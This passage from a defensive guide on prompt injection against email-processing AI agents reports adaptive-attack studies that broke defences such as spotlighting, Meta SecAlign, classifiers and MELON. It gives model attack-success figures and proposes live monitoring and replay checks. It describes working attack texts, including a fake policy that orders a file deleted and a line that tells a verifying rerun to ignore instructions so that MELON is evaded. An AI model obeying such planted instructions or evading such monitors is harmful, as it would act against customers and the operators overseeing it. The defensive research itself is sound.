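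The researchers used software that writes attack texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next set. Some versions searched for better wording by having a model suggest changes, and others used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model on its own successes. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. The table covers the automated results for prompt injection defences that the researchers tested on agents or as filters.

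| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundaries of text in the prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or hostile | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or hostile | 71% |
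| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of cases against spotlighting and sandwiching, and in 2% against Meta SecAlign. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios, and the human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

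Many of the successful texts looked like routine office instructions. One got past the Protect AI filter by describing a company policy that required logging every calendar change by deleting a certain file. Another defeated MELON by telling any system that was only summarizing the file to ignore the instructions, so the second run looked clean. That trick wouldn't defeat the paired-batch test, because the control runs leave out the hostile text.

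The attackers in the study had plenty of computing power, and in the tests of filters they received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger writing to a support desk may lack these advantages, but can practise on a private copy of a similar agent and get some feedback from a support agent that answers email. The spotlighting result applies to delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against, and not to datamarking or encoding. All 12 defences depend on a model resisting or recognising hostile text, so the results don't show that an attacker could break a design such as CaMeL, which withholds the text from the planner.

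Other studies found the same weakness. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past eight defences with success rates above 50%. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* had coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defences and write attacks tailored to them, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%. A small company can use the same method to test its own defence with a coding agent.

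The developer should separate finding an attack from measuring it. An attacking model, or a person who knows the system prompt and the rules, first searches for attacks on one set of batches for as long as the budget allows. The developer then freezes the best texts and runs them on at least 300 fresh batches. Results from the original batches would exaggerate the attack's success, because the attacker chose texts that happened to work there. If the attacker finds nothing, the developer has learned only that this much effort was not enough to find an attack.

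### How current models fare

Model developers now publish their own prompt-injection results. OpenAI separates direct attacks, which arrive through the chat, from indirect ones in material the agent processes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives 0.01% for that model's successor. The support agent has to withstand indirect attacks, which succeed far more often than direct ones. The table also draws on The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and on *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a second-hand account by the German consultancy ctsd.

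| Model | Test of indirect attacks | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests, average | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks in documents, email and web pages | 8.5% | ctsd |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same comparison | 4.8% | ctsd |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
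| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

These figures can't be used as a ranking because they come from different tests, as the three results for Claude Opus 5 show. The measured success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% if the 129 scenarios are independent. That result also applies only to Anthropic's own software, which may include protections that a company renting just the model would have to build itself.

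The table doesn't cover Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and a developer can't assume that a newer model resists more. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to indirect injection improved with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's system card for version 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a section on prompt injection in agents. A developer choosing one of these models should check that section for the number of attempts and the safeguards in use, as well as the headline rate.

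Results from older Claude models show how much those conditions matter. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to attack than others, so extrapolating from a single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent can exaggerate the danger, though repeated attempts still raise the success rate considerably. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 using a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted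 coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

The software around the model can matter even more. In LivePI, only one of 50 email attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, but all 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against it and each of the four other models. Zhao and colleagues traced this to OpenClaw, which passed group members' messages to the model in the user role but passed emails as tool results. Developers would not have learned this from the model's system card alone.

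None of these results measures how the agent handled other people's messages. Some of the tests put messages from several senders in one context. For instance, one of the attacker's goals in LivePI is to have the agent read recent mail and forward a summary. But these tests measure only whether the attacker's goal was met, so an agent that refused to forward the summary and then ranked a customer's emergency last would count as safe. BatchSafeBench compares the answers to other people's questions, but on older models that weren't using tools. For a current model that reads email in batches, the developer will have to run the paired test.

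### Signs of interference in live use

Tests can't cover every attack, so the software should keep checking for signs of interference after the agent goes live. Most of these checks need only ordinary code and the agent's log.

| Sign | Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The same new link or phrase in unrelated replies | An instruction aimed at the whole batch | Compare all replies from a run before sending any |
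| A reply with somebody else's order number or address | A leak between customers | Look up each number and address in the recipient's records |
| More complaints than emails, or a verdict for an unknown identifier | Forged records | Count the items in code |
| Several alerts losing priority in one run | A false rule about alerts | Compare the labels with the monitoring system's severity |
| An item with no result, or one item with several actions | An instruction to skip or redirect work | Match every action to an item |
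| A new memory note that states a general rule | An attempt to influence later runs | Hold the note for a person to read |

Each sign can also appear without an attack. During an outage, for example, many replies will rightly contain the same apology and a link to the status page. The harmless runs from the paired test show how often each sign appears without an attacker, which helps the developer set the thresholds.

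The software can also repeat part of the paired test on real mail. It would pick three of the day's 144 runs at random, process each item again in its own context with the tools switched off, and count how many decisions changed. Suppose 5% of decisions normally change. If the changes are independent, a batch of 20 would have five or more about 0.26% of the time, so with three replays a day, an alarm set at five changes would go off falsely about once every four months. If an attacker reached every batch and changed at least five decisions each time, the replays would detect it after about eight hours on average. They would probably miss a single hostile email. Replaying every run would catch more, but the company would be paying for separate calls anyway and could use their answers instead.
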